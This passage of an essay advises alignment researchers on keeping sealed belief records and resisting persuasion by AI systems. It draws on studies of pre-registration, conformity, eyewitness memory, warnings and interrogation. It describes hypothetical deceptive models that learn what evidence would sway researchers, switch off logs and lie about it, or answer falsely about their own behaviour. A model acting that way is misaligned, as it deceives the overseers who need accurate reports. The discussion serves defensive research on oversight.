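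Sealing a prediction by publishing its hash can fail in two ways. If the file contains only "0.25", a colleague can hash every probability from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which result matches. Adding a long piece of random text to the file before hashing it prevents this. A researcher could also seal one record that says 0.25 and another that says 0.75, then reveal only the more accurate one. Teams can avoid that by keeping a numbered list of every sealed record and opening all of them.

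Most researchers who keep a belief record are trying to avoid fooling themselves, so an email to a colleague is usually enough. Hashes are more useful when outsiders need to trust the result, as they might if a company said its staff had concluded a model was safe before talking to it.

### Keeping the record from the system

The system under study should not see the record. A sycophantic system could repeat the researcher's view back to them, and a system trying to persuade them could learn which evidence would change their mind and by how much. In the worked example, it would learn that a passed rerun would change the researcher's mind far more than an argument would, so it would do best to steer them towards a rerun it could pass.

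A record could also change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that models sometimes misbehave in tests because AI safety researchers seem to be looking for misbehaviour. They gave models passages written in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user and asked whether the conversation was a test. The models answered yes 13 to 27 percentage points more often when the writing resembled a researcher's, even when their instructions said they were serving real users.

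This shows that models pick up clues about who is writing, but doesn't explain why they then behave as they do. Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods can't separate sycophancy from scheming (deliberate, strategic deception) in the kind of test they examined. They didn't show any model a belief record, but if writing style alone gives a model a clue about what is going on, a document listing the researcher's expectations would give it a much better one.

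Another paper, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), looked for well-known psychological effects in AI agents, including the tendency to go along with a group that unanimously gives a wrong answer. One effect appeared only when the experimenters told the model what they were testing, while another appeared either way. Researchers may therefore cause some of the behaviour they predict by revealing the prediction.

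Records can leak to the system being studied. An agent may have access to the folder where the researcher saved the file, or a chatbot with a memory feature may have helped draft it. A record posted online in plain text is available to any model that can search the web. Paper and devices that the system can't reach are both reasonable places to keep the record.

### When a belief stays put and is wrong

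*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that illustrates the value and limits of written forecasts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it.

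| Change in time when AI was allowed | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Measured | 19% more |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the effect might have been slight. But the programmers were clearly too optimistic, and many hours of experience barely changed their minds.

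If they had only compared their forecasts with their later beliefs, they would have seen a shift from 24% to 20%, which looks like a small, sensible correction. The measured times showed the error. A record of beliefs can show that someone's view has changed but not that an unchanged view was wrong all along, so the record in the worked example names an auditor as well as a probability.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on a second experiment, which began in August 2025, and think AI probably speeds programmers up more now than before. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less (METR, 2026), but both confidence intervals include zero.

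METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, so the experiment probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task, although it compares two AI models with each other and not with working unaided.

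Belief records could have the same kind of selection problem. A researcher who chooses which claims to record will be tempted to leave out those they expect to look foolish on, which will make their scores misleadingly good. A team would be safer deciding in advance which occasions require a record, such as whenever someone asks a model to explain a failed test.

Learning about past errors may make people more careful, though the evidence is slight. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that its staff were thinking of the 2025 trial. But they may also do different work from the other respondents, or may have overcorrected.

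### How well researchers predict alignment results

A survey done before a well-known alignment result was published suggests that hindsight bias is a problem in this field too. Evans and his colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment. Before announcing it, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The blogger thezvi recounts in *On Emergent Misalignment* that those researchers found the real results highly surprising. Once the paper was out, a number of people online said they had expected it.

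The survey is good evidence that the result wasn't obvious in advance. It doesn't prove that any particular commenter misremembered their earlier view, because the commenters weren't the people surveyed. One commenter, after hearing about the survey, said he disagreed with those researchers. Evans described it to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey". It measured surprise, not probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores from it.

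One commenter had earlier predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably. thezvi accepts that this was correct but gives it little credit, since it would have fitted many different results. A vague entry in a belief record, such as "The model will probably behave oddly under pressure", has the same weakness because it is likely to come true whatever the researcher learns.

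### What pre-registration did for science

Scientists have much more experience with pre-registration than with belief records, and registered studies report far fewer successes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. Around 2000, researchers began registering such trials publicly, which meant naming the main outcome in advance.

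Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over the same decades. For example, patients in later trials received better standard care, which left new treatments less room to help.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the same period. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The comparison isn't a clean test, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Still, a 96% success rate is hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas.

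Both studies show that advance commitment changes what researchers report. Neither measured whether it makes their private beliefs more accurate, which is what a belief record is for. (Whether writing a view down makes people harder to persuade is a separate question.)

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a test is informative if its prediction follows from a good theory, and pre-registering a prediction from a bad theory doesn't improve the theory. They also doubt that filling in a registration form will lead people to think more deeply.

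This objection applies to the likelihood ratios in the worked record. The figures of 1.2 and 4 are guesses, and sealing them doesn't make them more accurate. If a model's arguments deserve a ratio of 3, a researcher who sticks to 1.2 will learn from them too slowly. The objection has less force against the rest of the record. Even if 0.25 was poorly chosen, having it in writing will show that the researcher went to 0.90 after an hour's conversation, and a series of Brier scores will eventually show whether the ratios need to change.

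Researchers also often depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the rest, one disclosed all of its departures and nine disclosed none. Many of the changes may have been sensible, but readers who saw the badge and didn't look up the plan would have assumed there weren't any.

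The most awkward case is a paper that recommended pre-registration. In *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported that findings from four laboratories held up unusually well when others repeated the experiments. They credited practices that included large samples and pre-registration. Critics then compared the article with the team's archived plans and found that the team had not pre-registered the analysis behind the main claim, although they had written that they did. The journal retracted the article in 2024.

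The retraction shows that even people who study pre-registration can misdescribe their own plans. Pre-registration still helped, but only once somebody else read the plans. A researcher who opens their belief record alone, after a model has persuaded them, could misread it in a similar way, for example by deciding that "independent rerun" had always included one that the model helped to design. The colleague named in the record should therefore read it first and write down what it requires before hearing what the researcher now believes.

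## Whether a written commitment protects against persuasion

A written record of a researcher's beliefs is clearly useful for noticing when their views have changed, because people remember their past beliefs poorly. It is much less certain that the record makes those views harder to change. If it does, the researcher could end up resisting good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Writing an answer down under group pressure

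The classic evidence for prevention comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They asked 101 students which of three lines was as long as a fourth, which people working alone almost never get wrong. The students learned other people's answers before giving their own, and on 24 of the 36 trials those answers were unanimously wrong. In one version the other people were actors sitting in the same room. In another, the students sat behind partitions and saw the answers as lights on a panel, which the experimenters secretly controlled.

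Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong answers they went along with on average.

| What students did first | Behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | 3.9 | Not tested |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet, to throw away afterwards | 1.4 | 1.7 |
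| Wrote on a signed sheet, to hand to the experimenter | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The erasable pad cut errors by about a third, but with only 11 to 13 students in each group, this result barely reached statistical significance. The paper sheets cut errors by about three-quarters, and signing them made no further difference behind the partitions. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated even the unsigned sheet as public, because someone could have read it. An answer in ink may also be harder to abandon simply because it is still there. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

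Resisting the group made these students more accurate because their first answers were nearly always right. The same wish to be consistent would presumably have led them to keep a wrong first answer too, but they rarely gave one on the line task.

The pressure in the line experiment also differed from that in a conversation with a language model, because nobody in the experiment offered reasons for their answers. Deutsch and Gerard distinguish normative influence, which comes from wanting to meet expectations, from informational influence, which comes from treating other people's answers as evidence. They thought that writing an answer down worked by giving students an expectation of their own to live up to. A written commitment should therefore help a researcher who is tempted to agree with a friendly assistant just to keep the conversation pleasant. It should help less when the assistant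 offers a reason the researcher hadn't considered.

A smaller result concerns the order of the trials. In half the trials, the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, which made students less sure of themselves. Students who did these harder trials first went along with 5.7 wrong answers in total, compared with 4.1 for those who did them second. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that giving in once makes it easier to give in again. If so, a researcher who has a few casual sessions with a model before writing the record may lose some of its benefit.

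### Early statements by eyewitnesses

A witness who hears a false account of a crime may later remember the false details as things they saw. Psychologists have tested whether giving a statement early prevents this, and their results conflict.

The encouraging evidence comes from *Protecting Against Misleading Post-event Information with a Self-Administered Interview* (Gabbert, Hope and colleagues, 2012). In two studies, participants watched a simulated crime, and half of them immediately wrote a statement using a structured form. All of them later encountered false details, in a news report in one study and in misleading questions in the other. Those who had written a statement forgot less and were less misled by the false details.

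In *Recalling a witnessed event increases eyewitness suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) expected a similar benefit and found the opposite. They showed 36 students an episode of the television thriller *24*. Half the students then answered 24 questions about it, such as what a terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant, while the others played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, all the students heard a recap that got eight details wrong, for example by replacing a hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag. In a final test, the students who had answered the early questions gave the false details about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. The researchers found the same effect in 60 older adults.

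A further experiment by Chan and colleagues helps explain why. They asked 48 students to report everything they remembered, whether it came from the episode or the recap. Students who had taken the early test recalled 21 percentage points more of the false details, but about as many of the correct ones as the other students (54% against 52%). They still remembered the syringe but had learned the chloroform rag better. The researchers also found some evidence that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to disrupt.

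The early questions may have drawn students' attention to the details they asked about. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, repeated the procedure with 132 students and added a group who took no early test but read a recap with the key details underlined in red. When the recap gave a false detail, this group repeated it 33% of the time, compared with 34% for students who had taken the early test and 23% for those who had neither the test nor the underlining. A witness who has just answered a question about a weapon knows that the weapon matters, and will probably pay attention when a later account mentions it. A witness who writes a statement in their own words gets fewer hints about which details matter.

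The results also depend on when people take the final test and how they encounter the false details. When Thomas and colleagues delayed the final test by 48 hours, the early test no longer increased errors from the false details. Students who had taken the early test got 60% of answers right, compared with 46% for those who had only read the plain recap. But Thomas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the harm lasted a week, and another in which a warning about the recap eliminated it. Butler's 2020 dissertation, *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility*, describes an experiment in which early recall made witnesses more suggestible to a spoken narrative but not to misleading questions.

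These differences don't fully explain the conflict. In *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson had participants complete the structured form, write a free account, or do neither. One to two weeks later, they gave 141 of them false details. Neither kind of statement made people less suggestible. The same form worked for Gabbert's team, so an early statement doesn't dependably protect memory.

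Unlike these witnesses, researchers can look at what they wrote. They lose this advantage if they write their conclusions from memory and open the record afterwards. Suppose a researcher notes that a model switched off a log before a test began, and the model later explains that it did so after the test, to save space. Because of the note, the researcher may pay more attention to that part of the explanation and remember it best. They should reopen the note and the log before writing about the incident.

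### A written probability that did not hold

Persuasion experiments usually ask people to rate their opinion before the conversation starts, and people still change their minds, as they did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Giving a rating first might have weakened the effect somewhat, but everyone gave one, so the experiments can't show how much people would have changed their minds without it.

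Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used a procedure much closer to a belief record. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the freelancers went through the same steps each time:

1. They recorded how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities.
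3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, then gave final probabilities.

Reading GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, and their research made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they weren't just copying GPT-4. But after about 16 hours of research each, they were right on about 74% of questions, no better than the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

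The written probabilities offered so little protection partly because the freelancers had few firm views to protect. They started at close to even odds on average because they knew little about the subjects. They also did their research after reading the AI's answer, and many took a failure to find anything against it as evidence for it. One freelancer, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

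Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose a non-expert has a 30% chance of finding an apparent contradiction when the answer is wrong and a 5% chance when it is right. Finding nothing is then about 1.4 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong (0.95/0.70). Someone who was 75% sure of the answer should become only about 80% sure.

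Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, but these didn't help. For the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. A researcher who wants a written probability to do more than document a change in their view should therefore do some of the research before reading the model's answer, so that their initial view rests on some evidence.

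### When an AI contradicts a person's own judgment

People can also resist an AI too much. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were doctors diagnosing skin cancer or growths in the colon. Others were members of the public who tried to spot deepfakes, false headlines or fake hotel reviews, judged whether other reviews were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI systems were right 77% of the time.

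People's own judgment conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only 1.7 times as likely to switch when it was right. This suggests that they rejected 80% of the AI's wrong answers mostly because they tended to keep their own answer whether or not the AI was right.

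People in these datasets resisted the AI far more than in the Anthropic trial, where analysts with a stated preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it. The AI systems mostly gave a verdict or a probability without arguing for it, which may be why people found them easy to ignore.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of commitment, because nobody compared people who had recorded a first answer with people who had only thought of one. In six of the datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice. In the other four, Berger and colleagues had to estimate how many people switched by comparing those who saw the AI's answer with a separate group who didn't.

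Berger and colleagues instead propose that a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers worked out how this would have performed by combining answers that people had given without AI. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The drawback is the extra labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

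Out of 1,000 typical cases, the person would be wrong and the AI right in about 210, and the person would be right and the AI wrong in about 130. Applying the average rates to these 340 disagreements gives the following rough results, which show what people lose by not switching.

| How the disagreement ends | Correct when the AI is right (of 210) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 130) | Total correct |
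|---|---|---|---|
| The person never switches | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person decides without seeing the advice | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| The person always switches | 210 | 0 | 210 |

People who saw the advice did better than they would have by ignoring it, but they would have done better still by always following it. They lost more by refusing good advice than they gained by refusing bad advice.

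### Why a deceptive system changes the sum

Compared with giving people advice, keeping the judgments separate raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the two methods do equally well when

10.4a = 11.9(1 − a)

The break-even point is therefore a = 11.9/22.3, or about 53%. The AI systems in the datasets were right 77% of the time, well above that.

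A deceptive system's accuracy could be far above that point on average but far below it on the questions that matter. A model that answers 980 ordinary coding questions correctly but gives false answers to 16 of 20 questions about its own behaviour is right 98% of the time overall and 20% of the time on those 20. If the same gains and losses applied, giving the model a vote on those 20 questions would lower accuracy by about 7 points compared with treating it as an adviser. The model might also choose lies that people would find plausible anyway. Even in the ordinary datasets, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, probably because cases that confuse an AI often confuse people too.

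But a system that is persuasive as well as deceptive makes a poor adviser. The advice method did better on the AI's mistakes only because people rejected 80% of them. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 talked students into wrong answers 57% to 82% of the time, so they rejected only 18% to 43%. That is worse than the 47% achieved by people who never saw the AI's answer. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that separate judgment can be safer even when the AI is wrong, if the AI argues well.

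When a question is about the system under study, it is sensible to keep the human judgments separate and not count the system's own. Someone still has to read what the model writes, but the people who decide whether the claim is true can work from the logs and test results. No experiment has tested this arrangement against a system that was actively deceiving people.

### Advice that comes after a first decision

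An easier way to preserve a person's own judgment is to make them decide before they see the AI's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this. Participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's answer. They asked for it in 27% of trials and tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the answer but could ask for a score showing how similar the AI rated the faces. They followed the AI less when they asked for the score, but again their overall accuracy did not improve.

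The last experiment, with 86 people, is the most relevant to belief records. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, people first registered a decision and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. When it disagreed, they switched 59% of the time if the AI was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. They told right advice from wrong much better than people did in the datasets Berger's team analysed, perhaps because they could look at the faces again. Their first decisions were right about 88% of the time and their final ones 93%. When people saw the AI's answer from the start, they were right about 92% of the time, which is too close to show that either method was better.

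Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow advice less once they have made their own decision, but their figures support this only weakly. People in the delayed condition saw advice only when they already disagreed with it, so they were bound to accept it less often. When the researchers also counted the trials where the person and the AI had agreed from the start, final answers matched the AI's slightly more often in the delayed condition.

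The delayed method also had a weakness. When the AI was wrong, people got about 62% of the pairs right with delayed advice, compared with 72% with immediate advice. This was mainly because people whose first decision matched the AI's error saw no disagreement and had no prompt to look again. A team that reviews a belief record only when the researcher's view has changed would miss the same kind of error, so it should also review some records where the researcher and the model agreed all along.

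### Does commitment just make people stubborn?

Written commitments may make researchers harder to persuade without making them more accurate. That would be harmful, because people already resist correction. People in the datasets analysed by Berger and colleagues refused about two-thirds of the corrections they needed, and in Kokje's last experiment people kept 41% of their wrong decisions after seeing the right answer. Those who did switch to the right answer were no more confident than people who were making mistakes. As AI systems improve, researchers will be wrong in a growing share of their disagreements with them.

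This objection is serious, but none of these results shows that recording an answer made people stubborn. They may trust their own judgment more than a machine's. The eyewitness studies varied whether people wrote a statement, but they tested memory. Only the line experiment varied whether people wrote down a judgment before others contradicted it. It found a large effect, but in a task where holding firm was always correct.

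A prediction written as a probability is probably easier to revise than a flat statement, because a person can move from 0.25 to 0.35 without feeling that they have given in. Someone who has written "the test is sound" can only keep that position or abandon it. The freelancers hired by Recchia and colleagues recorded probabilities and revised them freely, but they had weak opinions to begin with, so this is only slight evidence that the format helped.

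Recording what evidence would change the researcher's mind should also help, because staying consistent with the record would then mean revising when that evidence appears. If a researcher has written that the model passing an independent rerun would raise their probability from 0.29 to 0.62, and the model passes, staying at 0.29 would break the commitment. This is the best answer to the stubbornness objection, but nobody has tested it. A researcher who wanted to keep their original estimate could still find fault with the rerun.

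Sending the record to a colleague makes it harder to alter, but it also gives the researcher a reason to appear consistent. The students' erasable notes had a weaker effect than their permanent ones, which suggests that a record nobody reads until the review might entrench a view less than a prediction announced to the whole team. The difference may be small, since unsigned sheets that nobody would collect had as strong an effect as signed ones. Teams can probably do more to prevent entrenchment by treating a well-explained change of mind as a normal result of the work.

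### When to rely on the commitment

A written commitment is most likely to protect a researcher who has seen good evidence firsthand and then faces pressure that brings no new evidence. Someone who has read in a log that a model deleted a file is in much the same position as the students looking at the lines. If the model keeps denying it, or colleagues seem to have accepted the denial, a note written beforehand should make it easier to keep to what the log showed.

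A written commitment could also do harm if the first judgment was a guess and the model's output contains information the researcher lacks. A researcher who has written that their analysis code is correct may be slow to accept a model's correct report of a bug, even though they could confirm it in minutes by opening the file.

A written commitment may neither protect nor entrench a researcher's view if it wasn't firm to begin with and the researcher can't easily check the model's claims. The freelancers were in this position on surgery and Lojban, and alignment researchers often are when they interview a model about its motives. A colleague can still use the record to see how far the researcher's view moved and question the change.

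The reasons in the record can help a researcher tell these situations apart if the researcher noted whether each claim was based on a log, a base rate or a hunch. If a researcher abandons a log-based claim after a conversation, they should reread the log before accepting the change. Abandoning a hunch is less worrying, but the researcher should still ask whether the model gave them evidence or only a more confident guess.

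## Setting the conditions of contact: warnings, time limits and lessons from interrogation

Before talking to a persuasive system, researchers can decide what to read first, how long to talk, when to stop and which decisions must wait. Psychologists have studied warnings for decades. Most of the evidence on time limits comes from police interrogation, which differs from research in important ways.

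### A short warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their views on a political topic, talked with a language model that the researchers had told to change those views, then rated them again. Some first read a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

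Across both experiments, the warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a confidence interval of 37% to 60%. The effect looks smaller in points: on a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved about 8.4 points towards the model's side, and the warnings reduced this by about 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so a quarter isn't a proper estimate either, but the 48% figure is clearly rough.

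In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue. Knowing the side had no detectable extra benefit, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. This is convenient for researchers, who often don't know which view a model will argue for. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so a warning before an interview need not put researchers off using AI for coding.

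Participants gave their final ratings right after the conversation. People who have just read that a model may manipulate them might be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds, so some of the warning's apparent protection may reflect what they reported rather than what they believed. Orchinik and Rand also note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had a similar warning, but GPT-4.5 still talked most of them out of answers they were unsure about.

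The experiments didn't test whether warned people can still recognise a good argument. Suppose a persuader succeeds 90% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, and a warning halves both figures. The likelihood ratio for being persuaded stays at 4.5, so being persuaded is no stronger evidence for the claim than before. Failing to be persuaded becomes much weaker evidence against the claim, because its ratio rises from about 0.13 to 0.61. Such a warning helps a researcher who believes too much of what they hear, but it doesn't make them better at telling good arguments from bad.

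### When to give the warning

Older research suggests that a warning can have opposite effects before and after the argument arrives. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in two meta-analyses. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after a persuasive message, warnings reduced the message's effect by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average warned person changed their view less than about 65% of unwarned people did.

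In 20 studies that measured attitudes before the message, warnings moved people 0.37 standard deviations towards the view they were about to hear. The shift was largest when the warning described the speaker as an expert or said that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. Wood and Quinn think people agreed in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared when experimenters cancelled the message.

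A researcher should write the belief record before reading any warning, because the warning might alter the starting figure. The warning should also avoid making the system sound formidable. "This model may argue selectively" is probably safer than "This model has already won over three of your colleagues."

After people received a message, the protection from a warning depended on how much they cared about the topic. In six experiments that compared topics with and without immediate consequences for the participants, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on the topics with consequences and had almost no effect on the others. This is encouraging for researchers, who usually care about the answer. But in three studies the protection disappeared when experimenters gave people an unrelated task after the warning, so a warning that a researcher skims between meetings may do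 very little. Researchers would do better to read the warning just before the session and spend a few minutes writing down reasons for their present view, since people who listed their thoughts resisted strongly. The messages in these studies came within 15 minutes of the warning, so the results don't show whether a warning during staff training still helps months later.

People seem to have resisted by thinking of support for their own side and objections to the other, which a researcher who is wrong can do just as easily. Researchers might judge more fairly if they also listed what would count in the model's favour, but the experiments didn't test that.

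### Rehearsing arguments in advance

Inoculation, which psychologists named by analogy with vaccines, is another kind of preparation. People read weak versions of the arguments against their belief, along with refutations, before they meet stronger versions. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports a test of this on 168 students. The beliefs were health advice that almost everyone accepted, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. Without any attack, average belief was 12.4 on a 15-point scale. The table shows belief after an attack.

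| What students read before the attack | Attack used arguments they had seen refuted | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not applicable | 9.9 |
| Arguments for the belief | Not applicable | 10.5 |
| Refutations of two objections | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Both | 11.5 | 11.3 |

Refutations protected students almost completely against the arguments they had seen refuted, but not against new ones unless the students also read support for the belief. In two earlier experiments, refutations had protected people against new arguments too. The attack in those experiments came two days or a week after the refutations, and McGuire suggested that people need time to work out further defences.

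The basic inoculation effect has held up fairly well. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students. The students read an attack on a belief two to seven days after any preparation. Belief fell by 1.4 points among those who had read refutations, 2.2 among those who had read nothing and 2.4 among those who had read only supporting arguments. On one of the two topics, the benefits of antibiotics, refutations did not clearly work better than no preparation.

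A researcher who expects a model to blame a faulty test could rehearse that argument a few days beforehand. But the model may well argue something else, and an AI can write fast enough to make more claims in one conversation than anyone could prepare for.

Inoculation also protects a belief whether or not it is correct. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. When Fransen and colleagues tried the original truisms on students, none was still accepted widely enough to count as one. Beliefs about alignment are far less settled than health advice seemed in 1961, so researchers would do better to rehearse how they will check an argument than how they will rebut it. A plan such as "If it blames the grading program, I will read the lines that score refusals" prepares them for the argument without assuming that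 it is wrong.

### Teaching people how the system works

Learning how developers train language models may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some of their 274 participants spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a model in training. These participants predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the responses that would earn the highest reward. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

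The role-play cut the odds of doing what the chatbot wanted by 42% (confidence interval 4% to 65%), which would lower a 50% chance of agreeing to about 37%. No real money changed hands. People resisted the charity and the hotel as well as the dishonest request, so Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the training may also reduce useful persuasion.

It isn't clear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but the scores didn't predict who would resist. If the benefit comes from the information, the tutorial might do nothing for alignment researchers, who already know how models are trained. It might still help them if the benefit comes from having just thought about why a model writes as it does. Nobody has tested this, or how long the effect lasts.

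### What long interrogations can show

Interrogation is a much more extreme example of what prolonged contact can do. In *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, Drizin and Leo (2004) analysed 125 false confessions that resulted from police interrogation. Criminal Legal News reports that most such cases involved more than six hours of custody and questioning, while most routine interrogations last less than an hour. A standard police training manual recommends stopping after four hours except in unusual circumstances. According to the Innocence Project's *False Confessions*, interrogations that lead to a false confession last up to 16 hours on average.

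These figures don't show how much of the problem is due to length. Reid's *Does an interrogation that exceeds 6 hours mean that the resulting confession* (2011) points out that Drizin and Leo knew the length of only 44 of the 125 interrogations. Reid trains interrogators and has an interest in defending their methods, but the criticism is fair. Police also tend to question people longer about serious crimes, where lawyers are most likely to uncover a false confession later. A better comparison would include true confessions to similar crimes.

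A change of mind is also weaker evidence when it follows many attempts at persuasion. Suppose each session with a model has a 40% chance of convincing a researcher of a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Being convinced in a single session has a likelihood ratio of 2. Over five independent sessions, the chance of being convinced at least once is 92% if the claim is true and 67% if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.4. Someone who keeps going back until the model convinces them therefore learns little from being convinced. Researchers should limit the number of sessions on a question as well as their length.

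*Police-induced confessions* (2010), a review of the research, lists false evidence and minimisation (playing down how serious the crime is) as pressures on a suspect, along with the length of the interrogation. Isolation removes anyone who might contradict the interrogator, and a tired suspect may care more about ending the interrogation than about what happens afterwards. The review also identifies people at particular risk of confessing falsely, including adolescents and people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness, so the results may not apply well to healthy adult researchers.

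The psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson developed a widely used test of how suggestible people are under questioning. Test-takers hear a short story and answer questions about it, many of them misleading. The examiner then tells them firmly that they have made mistakes and asks the questions again. The test separately measures how often people accept a misleading question and how often they change an answer after criticism. Gudjonsson also described suspects who come to distrust their own memory and rely on the interrogator's account instead, sometimes to the point of believing they committed the crime.

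Interrogation can make people lose trust in their own memory, and this is probably the part of interrogation research most relevant to alignment. A model can generate a false claim that a researcher has misread a result, add an invented supporting detail, and repeat the claim each time the researcher objects. Unlike most suspects in an interrogation room, the researcher can open the file and check.

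Unlike suspects, researchers can also leave, sleep and phone a colleague, and they face arguments rather than threats of prison. Many people who confess falsely never believe their confession and only want the questioning to stop. Researchers therefore can't use the six-hour figure to decide how long an interview with a model should last. But freedom to leave doesn't help people who want to stay. Suspects generally want to go home and know that the interrogator is against them. Allan Brooks could have closed ChatGPT at any time during his three weeks of delusion, but he was enthralled.

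### False memories in survival school

The best experimental evidence from an interrogation setting concerns memory. Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013), in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, studied 861 US Navy and Marine personnel at a survival school. After classes and an exercise in evading capture, the trainees spent 72 hours in a mock prison camp. Instructors interrogated each of them for about half an hour, and slapped or otherwise physically punished those who didn't cooperate. The trainees also went without food and sleep for long periods.

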